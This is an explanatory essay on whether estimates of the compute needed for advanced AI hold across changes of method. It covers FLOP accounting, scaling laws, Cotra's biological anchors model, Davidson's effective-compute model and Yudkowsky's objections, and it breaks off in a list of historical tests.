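# Whether compute requirements for AI carry over across paradigm shifts

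## What a compute requirement is and what changes in a paradigm shift

Compute is the arithmetic that chips carry out while an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns and when people use it. Many forecasters of advanced AI estimate how much compute a capability will need and when somebody will be able to afford that much. These estimates depend on the methods in use at the time, which have changed several times. Researchers went from handwritten programs to neural networks (systems that learn numerical settings from examples), then from one neural network design to another, and lately from training on text alone to adding trial and error afterward. Forecasters disagree about whether an estimate made before such a change still holds after it.

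### Counting computation

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines these as any mathematical operations on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. One multiplication, for example, is one FLOP. Here FLOP refers to a total number of operations, while chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which some 17,000 H100s could perform in a year at full speed.

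Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a system. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common approximation, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable settings in the network) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Inference compute is the FLOP needed for each use, such as a chess move or an answer. Developers pay for training once and can copy the result as often as they like, while every use adds to the cost of inference.

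Training and inference compute can substitute for each other within limits. A chess program with more time per move searches deeper and plays better without having learned anything new. *GATE* assumes that one to two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of extra inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of extra training compute, and that this substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude. If it takes two orders of magnitude to replace one, a system trained with 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times its usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^31 FLOP. A requirement stated in training compute therefore always depends on an assumed amount of inference compute, which is usually left unstated.

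### Task, level and method

A compute requirement is the least compute with which a stated method reaches a stated level of performance on a stated task. The number has no definite meaning unless all three are specified. Hernandez and Brown (2020) specify them in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their task was to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The required level was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the right label was among the system's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, had reached that level, and EfficientNet, a 2019 design, matched it with one forty-fourth of the compute.

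The accuracy level has to be chosen carefully, because a small change in it can make a large difference to the measured saving in compute. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold saving instead of a 44-fold one, even though AlexNet's accuracy would have been almost the same.

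A compute requirement depends on the method as well as the task, but people tend to leave the method out, as in "the compute needed for human-level AI". Hernandez and Brown guess that matching AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, simply by enlarging DQN, a game-learning system from 2013, could easily have taken a thousand or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody ran that experiment. Most compute requirements that matter to forecasters are also extrapolations, for capabilities that nobody has yet built.

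### Scaling laws

The usual tool for extrapolating is a scaling law, a fitted curve that gives a method's performance as a function of compute, model size or data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) and recorded the loss of each, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. They put the part of the loss that no model can remove at 1.9, since text is never fully predictable. The rest followed this curve, with C for training compute in FLOP:

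loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The right-hand side is about 2.3 at 10^17 FLOP and about 1.8 at 10^18. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the remaining removable loss, from any starting point on the curve. The curve also gives the compute required to reach a chosen loss. Halving the removable loss, for example, requires about 1,700 times the compute.

That second number is very sensitive to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues note that an earlier team, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, got an exponent of 0.154 rather than 0.093. At 0.154, halving the removable loss takes only about 90 times the compute. A scaling law describes a particular method on particular data, and even without a paradigm shift it should be applied cautiously outside the measured range.

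### Comparing an old method with a new one

Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10^20. The new method uses a third of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 3. The gain is always relative to a reference algorithm, which here is the old method.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure an improvement by comparing two systems trained with the same compute, C, one the old way and one with the improvement. They then estimate how much compute, C′, the old way would need to match the improved system's performance. The gain is C′ divided by C. Often nobody has trained the larger old-style system, so only a lower bound is available. For example, Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests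 of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests is at least 20.

The same improvement can produce very different gains on different tasks. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned on human examples and preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions and none on many other language tests. If the old method's performance levels off below the new one's, no amount of compute will let it match the new method, so the gain is undefined.

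Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, relative to some reference year or method. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP on a method with a gain of 3 has 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the physical compute of the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while algorithms became 25 times as efficient, which implies that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. They interpret this as how much someone in 2018 would have to scale up 2012 methods to match 2018 results. The measure is convenient, but *GATE*, which uses it as its main input, acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses gains that vary with the amount of compute.

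### What counts as a paradigm shift

Here, a paradigm is a family of methods that turn compute into capability in the same basic way. A paradigm shift happens when one such family replaces another as the leading approach to a task. People can disagree about whether methods work in the same basic way, as two current techniques illustrate.

A mixture-of-experts model divides a network into many parts and runs only a few of them on each token. It is still a transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues count it as a twofold saving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions it among the modest differences between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart. All of this suggests a refinement, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites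 estimates of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Both estimates come from studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute.

In reasoning training, developers take a trained language model and reward it for reaching correct answers by writing out long chains of reasoning. The network's design can stay the same, and Epoch AI counts both this technique and the transformer as "software progress". But developers now use compute to generate and reward attempts as well as to predict text, and Forethought says this training probably produced the largest single performance gain of the last few years.

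*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the boundary between paradigms as a matter of degree. It places AI methods in a family tree and compares them by how recently a future system's branch would have split from that of today's language models. The split could come after the transformer (2017), or before it but still within modern deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), which the essay dates to 2010. People who say that AI needs "a new paradigm" may mean either.

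One could try to settle the matter by effect, and call a change a shift whenever it moves compute requirements a long way. That would be circular, since how far requirements move is the thing to find out. The way a method uses compute is a better test, though a rough one. By that test, the move from handwritten rules to learning is plainly a shift and mixture-of-experts is probably a refinement. The transformer and reasoning training sit near the line, but a forecaster writing just before either of them faced the same problem whatever the label. The transitions that serve as test cases are these:

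- 1997 to 2017, chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them with rules that people had designed. DeepMind's AlphaZero, in 2017, learned its scoring from games against itself.
- 2012, image recognition. AlexNet started the move to deep neural networks, away from programs that depended on visual features chosen by hand.
- 2016 to 2017, Go. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained partly on human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero dispensed with the human games.
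- 2017, translation and language modelling. Transformers began to displace recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard recurrent design was the LSTM (long short-term memory).
- 2024, reasoning models. Developers began to add large amounts of reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the outcomes of a model's own attempts) to pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text).

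### What a shift can do to a requirement

Take a task and a level for which the old method needs 10^24 FLOP, and let a new method replace it.

The requirement may stay at 10^24 FLOP, since useful changes do not always reduce the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a technique that cuts the time and energy of a training run while the FLOP count stays the same. A new paradigm could be attractive for similar reasons, or because it can handle tasks the old one could not, and still need at least as much compute for the old task.

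The requirement may change by a constant factor, say to a third, at every scale. On a graph of performance against compute, with compute marked in factors of ten, the curve shifts sideways without changing slope. This case is easy for forecasters because one measurement at any scale can correct every old estimate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, as an example of an improvement that helped consistently across model sizes.

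Or the factor may depend on scale, because the slope of the curve changes. Forethought gives the example of a hypothetical method that reduces compute by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. In a test at the smaller scale, it would look like a minor improvement. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers also grew with scale. A comparison at a single level of performance can't show whether the factor is constant or growing. For example, Hernandez and Brown calculated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than an earlier recurrent system to reach the same translation quality, which is consistent with either.

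Finally, training FLOP may stop being the right thing to count. Davidson and colleagues describe a technique in which a language model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. This improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 26. The extra training takes about 0.05% of the compute used in the original run, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute as before. The technique therefore saves a lot of compute if the goal is to find out whether a problem can be solved at all, but it may use more overall if a billion such problems have to be answered. FLOP may also be too narrow a unit once most compute goes to inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page announced an index that rates inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

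### Why forecasters care

Forecasters care about the compute requirement because it affects the date they predict. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses four inputs (spending on training, the price-performance of hardware, the rate of algorithmic progress and a compute requirement) to estimate, for each year, the probability that somebody trains a transformative system. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" takes a similar approach. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete as a function of effective training compute. Such models depend on a conversion rate between compute used with the methods behind the estimate and compute used with the methods people will actually use, and a paradigm shift can change that rate. How much an error in the requirement shifts the forecast depends on how fast compute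 grows. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a requirement that is too high by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast a little over four years late. If compute only doubled each year, the same error would make the forecast about ten years late.

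## The view that requirements carry over with a steady discount

The simplest way to handle changes of method is to treat them as a steady discount on compute requirements. A forecaster estimates how much compute a capability would take with today's methods, lowers that figure by the same percentage each year for expected improvements, and looks for the year in which somebody can afford the reduced amount. Paradigm shifts need no separate treatment, because the yearly percentage is an average that includes their effect.

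The case for applying a steady discount starts from the idea that knowledge and computation can substitute for each other. Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). A program could play Go by searching every possible continuation of the game. This would take vastly more compute than exists, so people had to find cleverer methods, but in a sense those methods only reduced the compute needed for something already possible. If the same is true of intelligence in general, even designers who understand very little could achieve any capability with enough compute, and every later insight would reduce the amount needed.

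This argument doesn't show that the reduction is steady. The evidence for steadiness is historical, and Epoch AI presents it in a summary of the best-known forecast of this type. Researchers proposed many of the designs behind modern deep learning decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. Compute had also grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, far more than the 44-fold gain in efficiency that Hernandez and Brown measured. If good methods tend to turn up once the hardware can support them, and contribute much less than the hardware does, a smooth average may be accurate enough even though individual insights come irregularly.

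### Cotra's estimate for 2020 methods

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the forecast that Epoch AI summarised. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. A model counted as transformative if running many copies of it would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. The methods of 2020 included whatever researchers could design in roughly two to five years of trying, which allowed for some engineering but not major discoveries.

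For most of her estimates she used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, and comes from scaling laws for existing systems.

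Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly one per synapse. She set F ten times higher, at 10^16, because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She estimated P at about 3 × 10^14 from the fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters in existing neural networks. With her values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, such a model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each takes a subjective year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the total is 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Her median for long horizons, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, was 10^38.

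Cotra was least sure of the horizon length, H. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but a model that has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do might need months of experience before anyone could tell whether it was improving. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, and added three estimates based on other biological quantities. For each of the six, she chose a weight, a rate at which better methods would reduce the requirement, and a limit on the total reduction by 2100.

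| Starting point | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Time to halve | Limit on reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
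| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough. She also ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and lowered the probability of anything up to 10^27 FLOP. She reasoned that if a transformative model had required so little compute, some company would probably have trained one.

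This approach depends less on current methods than an ordinary extrapolation does. Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that someone could have done the core of the calculation in 1950 or 1960, using a rough estimate of the brain's computing power and the theory that data needs grow with model size. They might have reached the same central figure, and would have expected better algorithms to reduce it by one to three orders of magnitude by now. Cotra saw this as a strength but also as a possible criticism, since an estimate that comes out the same in any decade uses little of what researchers have learned in between. Her main protection against new methods was the width of her probability distribution, which covers about 22 orders of magnitude. A method that cut the requirement a thousandfold would shift the distribution by only three.

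### The discount and the allowance for breakthroughs

Cotra distinguished two kinds of algorithmic progress, in a passage that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Incremental progress comes from steady improvements to network designs and learning algorithms. A "breakthrough" makes it feasible to train a transformative model when doing so had been impossible or astronomically expensive.

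For incremental progress, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years in most cases because she expected slower progress on a transformative model. Researchers can't work directly on a model that nobody has trained yet, the way they can on a benchmark like ImageNet, and such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. If the compute needed halves every two and a half years, methods become about 1.3 times as efficient each year.

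Cotra had even less basis for the limits on the total reduction. She told Filan she "basically made up" these numbers. She thought they mattered less than the rate, because they would take effect only after about 2060.

Cotra's model accounts for breakthroughs through the 10% probability that none of the six estimates is high enough. She let this probability fall gradually to 3% by 2100, because researchers might find a way to do what was impossible with 2020 methods. In the other 90% of her distribution, requirements fall only through the smooth discount, so a new paradigm never cuts a requirement from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to 3 × 10^31 in a single year.

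Epoch AI reports that Cotra thought her model gave too low a probability for the later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Epoch AI suggests reading the result as a "soft upper bound" on the date. Holden Karnofsky defends the method on similar grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of such forecasts, objected that the builders of advanced AI would use computing power in a quite different way. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made.

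The safest form of the view treats the compute estimate as an upper bound. New methods don't take away old ones, so if 10^34 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods, it will still be enough after any number of paradigm shifts. But this assumes that the old methods can reach the goal at all, and we can't tell from an upper bound how far below it the true requirement is.

### Davidson's use of effective compute

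Tom Davidson, who led the study described earlier on improving trained models with little extra compute, extended Cotra's approach in 2023. His model has the same starting point as hers, which Trent Kannegieter quotes in a reply to him: "2020-era algorithms are powerful enough to reach AGI, if only provided enough compute." AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly everything people can do. Davidson's model then tracks the effective compute of the largest training run.

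*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which reworks Davidson's model with newer data, explains how the model derives economic effects from effective compute. Davidson assumed that going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that reaching 100% takes another four. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts investment and takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. With these feedback effects, the step from 20% to 100% takes about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

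In this kind of accounting, a new paradigm with a compute-equivalent gain of 100 adds two orders of magnitude to effective compute, a third of the way from 1% to full automation. The gain counts the same whether it comes from one big idea or dozens of small refinements. This assumes that the 2020 algorithms could reach full automation with enough compute. If they couldn't, no amount of effective compute measured relative to them corresponds to full automation. Kannegieter thinks AI is still a major breakthrough or two away from needing much less data and compute, and points out that anyone who doubts that scaling existing language models will lead to AGI should expect to need more than additional compute.

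### What happened to the forecasts

By 2026, Alexander could check the forecasts against several years of data. His retrospective used a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox had published in 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of compute would fall, though they ignored that training runs were getting longer. Their large error was in algorithmic progress. They had expected the efficiency of methods to rise about 30% a year, but it tripled each year.

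By these figures, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while the forecasters had expected about 2.8-fold. Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives somewhat different totals (12-fold growth against an expected 2.5-fold), but it also reports that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

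The difference between an annual factor of 1.3 and one of 3 compounds quickly. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would fall to about 6 × 10^33 at the slower rate and about 4 × 10^31 at the faster one. The second figure is about 150 times lower, even though the calculation involves no new paradigm. The faster rate would also reach Cotra's thousandfold limit for that estimate, which she meant to last until 2100, in a little over six years, so anyone who corrected her rate would have to correct her limits too.

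Alexander explains the error by saying that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. He says later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, where there is still a lot of room for improvement. This finding helps to excuse Cotra, who had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. But it's also a problem for the steady discount, because if the rate depends this much on the task, a forecaster needs to know the rate for a task that no system can yet do.

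Still, the framework gave better forecasts once people put in better numbers. Davidson's model originally had full automation arriving around 2040, and *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* moves this to about 2030. Faster growth in effective compute brings the date forward only to late 2034, and a new estimate of the requirement accounts for the rest. The paper assumes that the best systems of late 2024, with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. It then follows Davidson's steps to estimate that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, instead of the original 10^36. The 2.5% is a rough judgement, but a few years of experience with real systems had still lowered the estimated requirement about 5,000-fold. The ability to make such corrections is a real advantage of forecasting with effective compute, but it also means that the updated model's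 success is poor evidence that the FLOP figure from 2020 was right.

### Are reasoning models only a kink?

Yudkowsky had expected a shift so large that nobody could sensibly count it as algorithmic progress, but Alexander wrote in February 2026 that "no such shift has occurred." He attributes improvements since 2020 to more compute and to methods whose value can be expressed as a multiple of compute. He sees two kinks in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. He considers the second interesting but too small to explain much of the forecasting error, and notes that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring.

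Part of this is a weaker test than it appears, because anyone can calculate a multiplier afterwards for any improvement that the old method could have matched with more compute. A stricter test is whether forecasters knew the multiplier beforehand. They had expected 1.3 a year, but the true figure was 3.

The 2024 kink doesn't look small in terms of performance, since Epoch AI (2026) credits reasoning models with sustaining an acceleration on leading benchmarks. Alexander's judgement that it was small is easier to defend when the aim is to predict dates. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, even a one-time hundredfold gain brings a forecast forward by only about two years. Some of the gain may well have been one-time. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep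 increasing compute for reinforcement learning at the same rate.

The FLOP figure depends on where reasoning training would fit in Cotra's formula. She partly anticipated this kind of training. In her interview with Filan, one of her examples of a single data point was spending an hour on a difficult mathematics problem and then checking the answer in the back of the book. This is close to what developers now do when they reward a model for correct answers. Cotra also listed ways researchers might avoid the compute required for such long horizons. They could train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, chain many of these together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate the result. She also discussed the possibility that predicting text would account for nearly all of the training compute, with only a little further training needed for longer tasks.

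The framework has a place for reasoning models, as Alexander's argument requires, but they enter through H, the horizon length, rather than the yearly discount. Cotra's median requirement falls from 10^38 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP if a horizon of hours is enough where she had thought a year might be necessary. Her discount, at one halving every two years, would take 23 years to produce that reduction of about 3,300-fold. Nobody has measured how much reasoning training shortens the horizon in her sense, and the true effect could be far smaller. Still, the calculation shows that within her framework a change of training method could outweigh more than two decades of steady improvement.

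The kink affected something Cotra wasn't measuring, which is also less reassuring than Alexander suggests. Her formula assumes that each model needs a fixed amount of compute to run per subjective second, but a reasoning model's performance varies with how long it works on an answer. Like any training requirement, her total therefore holds only for an assumed amount of inference compute.

### A new paradigm on existing hardware

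One version of the view doesn't need the old method to be capable of everything. In an exchange reprinted in Alexander's 2022 review, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed handwritten rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which more compute makes it better and above which returns diminish steeply. New algorithms use compute somewhat more efficiently and have a much larger range, so their performance can keep rising after the old algorithm's has levelled off.

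Xu's answer is that the performance of the best method available at each amount of compute carries over, rather than the requirement of any particular method, since the old method may never reach the goal. That trend might be smooth even if every individual method eventually stalls. Kosoy found this suspicious and asked why one relation between compute and performance should persist across very different algorithms. Xu pointed to past progress, which can support the trend only over the range of compute already used.

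Alexander relies on a similar idea in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), which answers people who think AGI must be far away because large language models can't become AGI. He estimates how long the next paradigm might take using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the likely remaining wait is as long as the wait so far. His numbers fit a version in which, if s years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of waiting more than another t years is s/(s + t). Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 16 years ago, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Each estimate uses only one past interval, so he is reasoning from near-total ignorance, but this is enough to cast doubt on the claim that a new paradigm must be decades away.

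He then argues that a new paradigm would take effect quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the hardware, so a company that believed in a new method in 2030 could soon use it to train a model the size of a human brain. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have, after which progress would resume from the same point and at the same rate as before.

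This is a claim about the pace of progress, and it can be true when the claim about FLOP is false. Suppose a forecaster expects language models to reach some capability in 2031 with 10^30 FLOP of training. Language models stall in 2028, and developers switch to a new method that reaches the capability in 2031 with 10^28 FLOP of training and a lot more inference compute. The forecaster is right about the date but overestimates the training requirement by a factor of 100. If researchers instead don't find the new method until 2036, and it needs exactly 10^30 FLOP, the forecaster is five years off despite having the correct requirement.

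The availability of hardware supports only part of Alexander's conclusion. It removes most of the delay between discovering a method and using it at full scale, but it doesn't determine how well the method will perform. For progress to continue from the same point, the new method has to perform about as well as the old one when developers first run it on their existing hardware. Developers have good reason not to switch to a method that performs worse, but nothing similar prevents the new method from performing much better. Progress would then jump ahead, and the old compute requirement would turn out to have been far too high.

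## The view that a requirement estimated in one paradigm says little about the next

Anyone who applies a steady discount has to know how much compute a capability needs with today's methods and how quickly better methods will lower that. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasters know neither. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented conversation in which he debates first the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and eventually Open Philanthropy in 2020, about Cotra's report. His opponents' replies are his own guesses at what they would say.

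In his account, the date of AGI depends on the hardware available, on what researchers know, and on a function that gives the hardware needed at each level of knowledge. Write H(t) for the hardware available in year t, K(t) for knowledge in that year and R for the function. AGI then becomes feasible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can plot hardware (H), which has grown steadily for decades, but they have no good measure of knowledge (K). They know almost nothing about the compute requirement (R), except that it falls as knowledge grows. Because people rarely lose knowledge once they have it, available hardware should eventually meet the requirement, and Yudkowsky is confident that AGI will arrive at some point. But predicting when requires knowing all three quantities.

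He illustrates this with his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

Cotra's model calculates R from its estimate for 2020 methods and a steady discount. Yudkowsky rejects both. He argues that the first successful design may not even have the properties in her formula, such as a number of parameters to train. It might include a large component that isn't a neural network. He doesn't think a wide probability distribution solves this, because it would still cover the wrong quantities.

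Yudkowsky also thinks the requirement could fall below what the brain itself uses. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, while a chip can carry out a billion steps a second, one after another. A serial machine can imitate a parallel one without extra operations, but the reverse often fails, because many steps need the result of the step before. A chip may therefore need few operations for some tasks that take the brain a huge number. Holden Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, took Yudkowsky to expect AGI software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's, and said he wouldn't bet on that for the coming decades.

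### What Moravec counted

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which estimated that a whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec based this estimate on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He also projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, so his hardware forecast was very good.

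Yudkowsky's essay portrays Moravec as concluding that strong AI would arrive around 2010, but commenters disputed this. One quoted Moravec as saying that the necessary computer would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and inferred that he expected AI to have large effects between those dates. Another pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives the date as 2028. A third said Moravec thought serious research could begin once hardware was affordable, with results to follow.

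Moravec counted the operations needed to run a mind and made no separate allowance for training one. Yudkowsky explains why this wasn't an obvious oversight in 1988, although it looked like one by 2020. In 1988, a programmer who wanted a computer to play chess wrote a search algorithm and ran it. The programmer might do some trial runs to adjust the value of a knight against a bishop, but nothing that used millions of times as much compute as a game. Researchers could train neural networks only a few layers deep, because the signals that adjust the settings became too small or too large in deeper networks. Yudkowsky says that even in 1999 he expected an AGI to learn while it was thinking, without a separate training phase.

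The later paradigm made training the main compute requirement. Moravec's brain-equivalent computer, at 10^13 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^20 operations in a year. If one operation counts as one FLOP, it would have taken some 300 years to train GPT-3, which required about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's median estimate for training a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which would have taken the same computer about 100 trillion years.

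In the dialogue, Moravec defends his estimate by saying that it could hardly be off by more than three orders of magnitude, a gap that hardware progress would close in only ten years. That margin is sensible for uncertainty about the brain's speed. But it doesn't account for training compute, which is a total number of operations, whereas Moravec estimated operations per second.

In the years between, even researchers who believed in learning from data had no way to use a lot more compute. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how its customers would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. According to Yudkowsky, the team didn't train one much larger model instead because wider networks didn't help much and deeper ones didn't work. A forecaster in 2007 who tried to calculate how much compute those methods needed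 for human-level AI would have had no trend of performance improving with compute to extrapolate.

Karnofsky doesn't count Moravec's forecast as a failure. His own median for transformative AI was around 2060, so he found a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive, given that most people at the time would have said the technology was nowhere in sight. This is a reasonable defence of the date, and a stronger one if Moravec meant 2028, but it doesn't defend the compute requirement. If human-level AI does arrive around 2028, it will be because companies paid for training runs that Moravec's calculation left out, on far more hardware than one machine of 10^13 operations per second.

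### Twenty watts

The human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know roughly how a brain turns food into electrical signals and how a chip uses current, and the two processes are so different that comparing their power use is useless. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AGIs will also use computation in very different ways. Comparing how many operations they perform seems more sensible only because we know so little about how either one uses those operations.

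Yudkowsky applies this objection to every forecast of this kind. Around 2006, someone corrected Moravec's omission by adding up the computation in all the brains that evolution went through on the way to humans, and got about 10^43 operations. Cotra then estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized network instead. Each forecaster counted a different quantity, but Yudkowsky thinks they all made the mistake of assuming that engineers would use a resource the way some earlier process had.

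Karnofsky answered that he would take an analysis based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as its power use rose, if machines showed insect-like abilities at around the power consumption of an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions and power doesn't. He also sees more reason to expect that programmers can match the brain's use of computation than that engineers can match its use of energy.

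This is a good answer to the charge that compute is an arbitrary thing to measure, but a weaker defence of applying one method's compute requirement to another. The clearest evidence that AI improves with compute comes from scaling laws, and a scaling law for transformers can't show how much compute the method after transformers will need.

Yudkowsky does suggest a better way to use biological comparisons, for people who insist on them. In 1960, someone with unlimited compute and almost no understanding of minds might have had to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43 operations. With perfect understanding, the requirement might fall toward the compute needed to run a single brain. Training by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network's settings to reduce its errors, had already brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude below evolution's. Further discoveries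 should lower it more. He calls this a clever argument for getting "a slightly better answer" out of a mistaken approach, and warns against using it to predict dates. Still, the argument implies that an old estimate gives some idea of whether the next one will be higher or lower.

### Two tests on the past

Open Philanthropy's imagined reply is that Cotra's discount already covers new methods. Yudkowsky's objection is that developers won't take her imagined route a little more efficiently each year. They will look for a cheaper route, which may use compute in a different way. To show what a smooth discount implies, he applies it to the past. If the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two or three years, he says, two things should be possible:

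- matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a design from before the transformer and no technique invented after 2017, using only about 2 times GPT-2's compute;
- playing Go at a professional level with the methods of 2006, using 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

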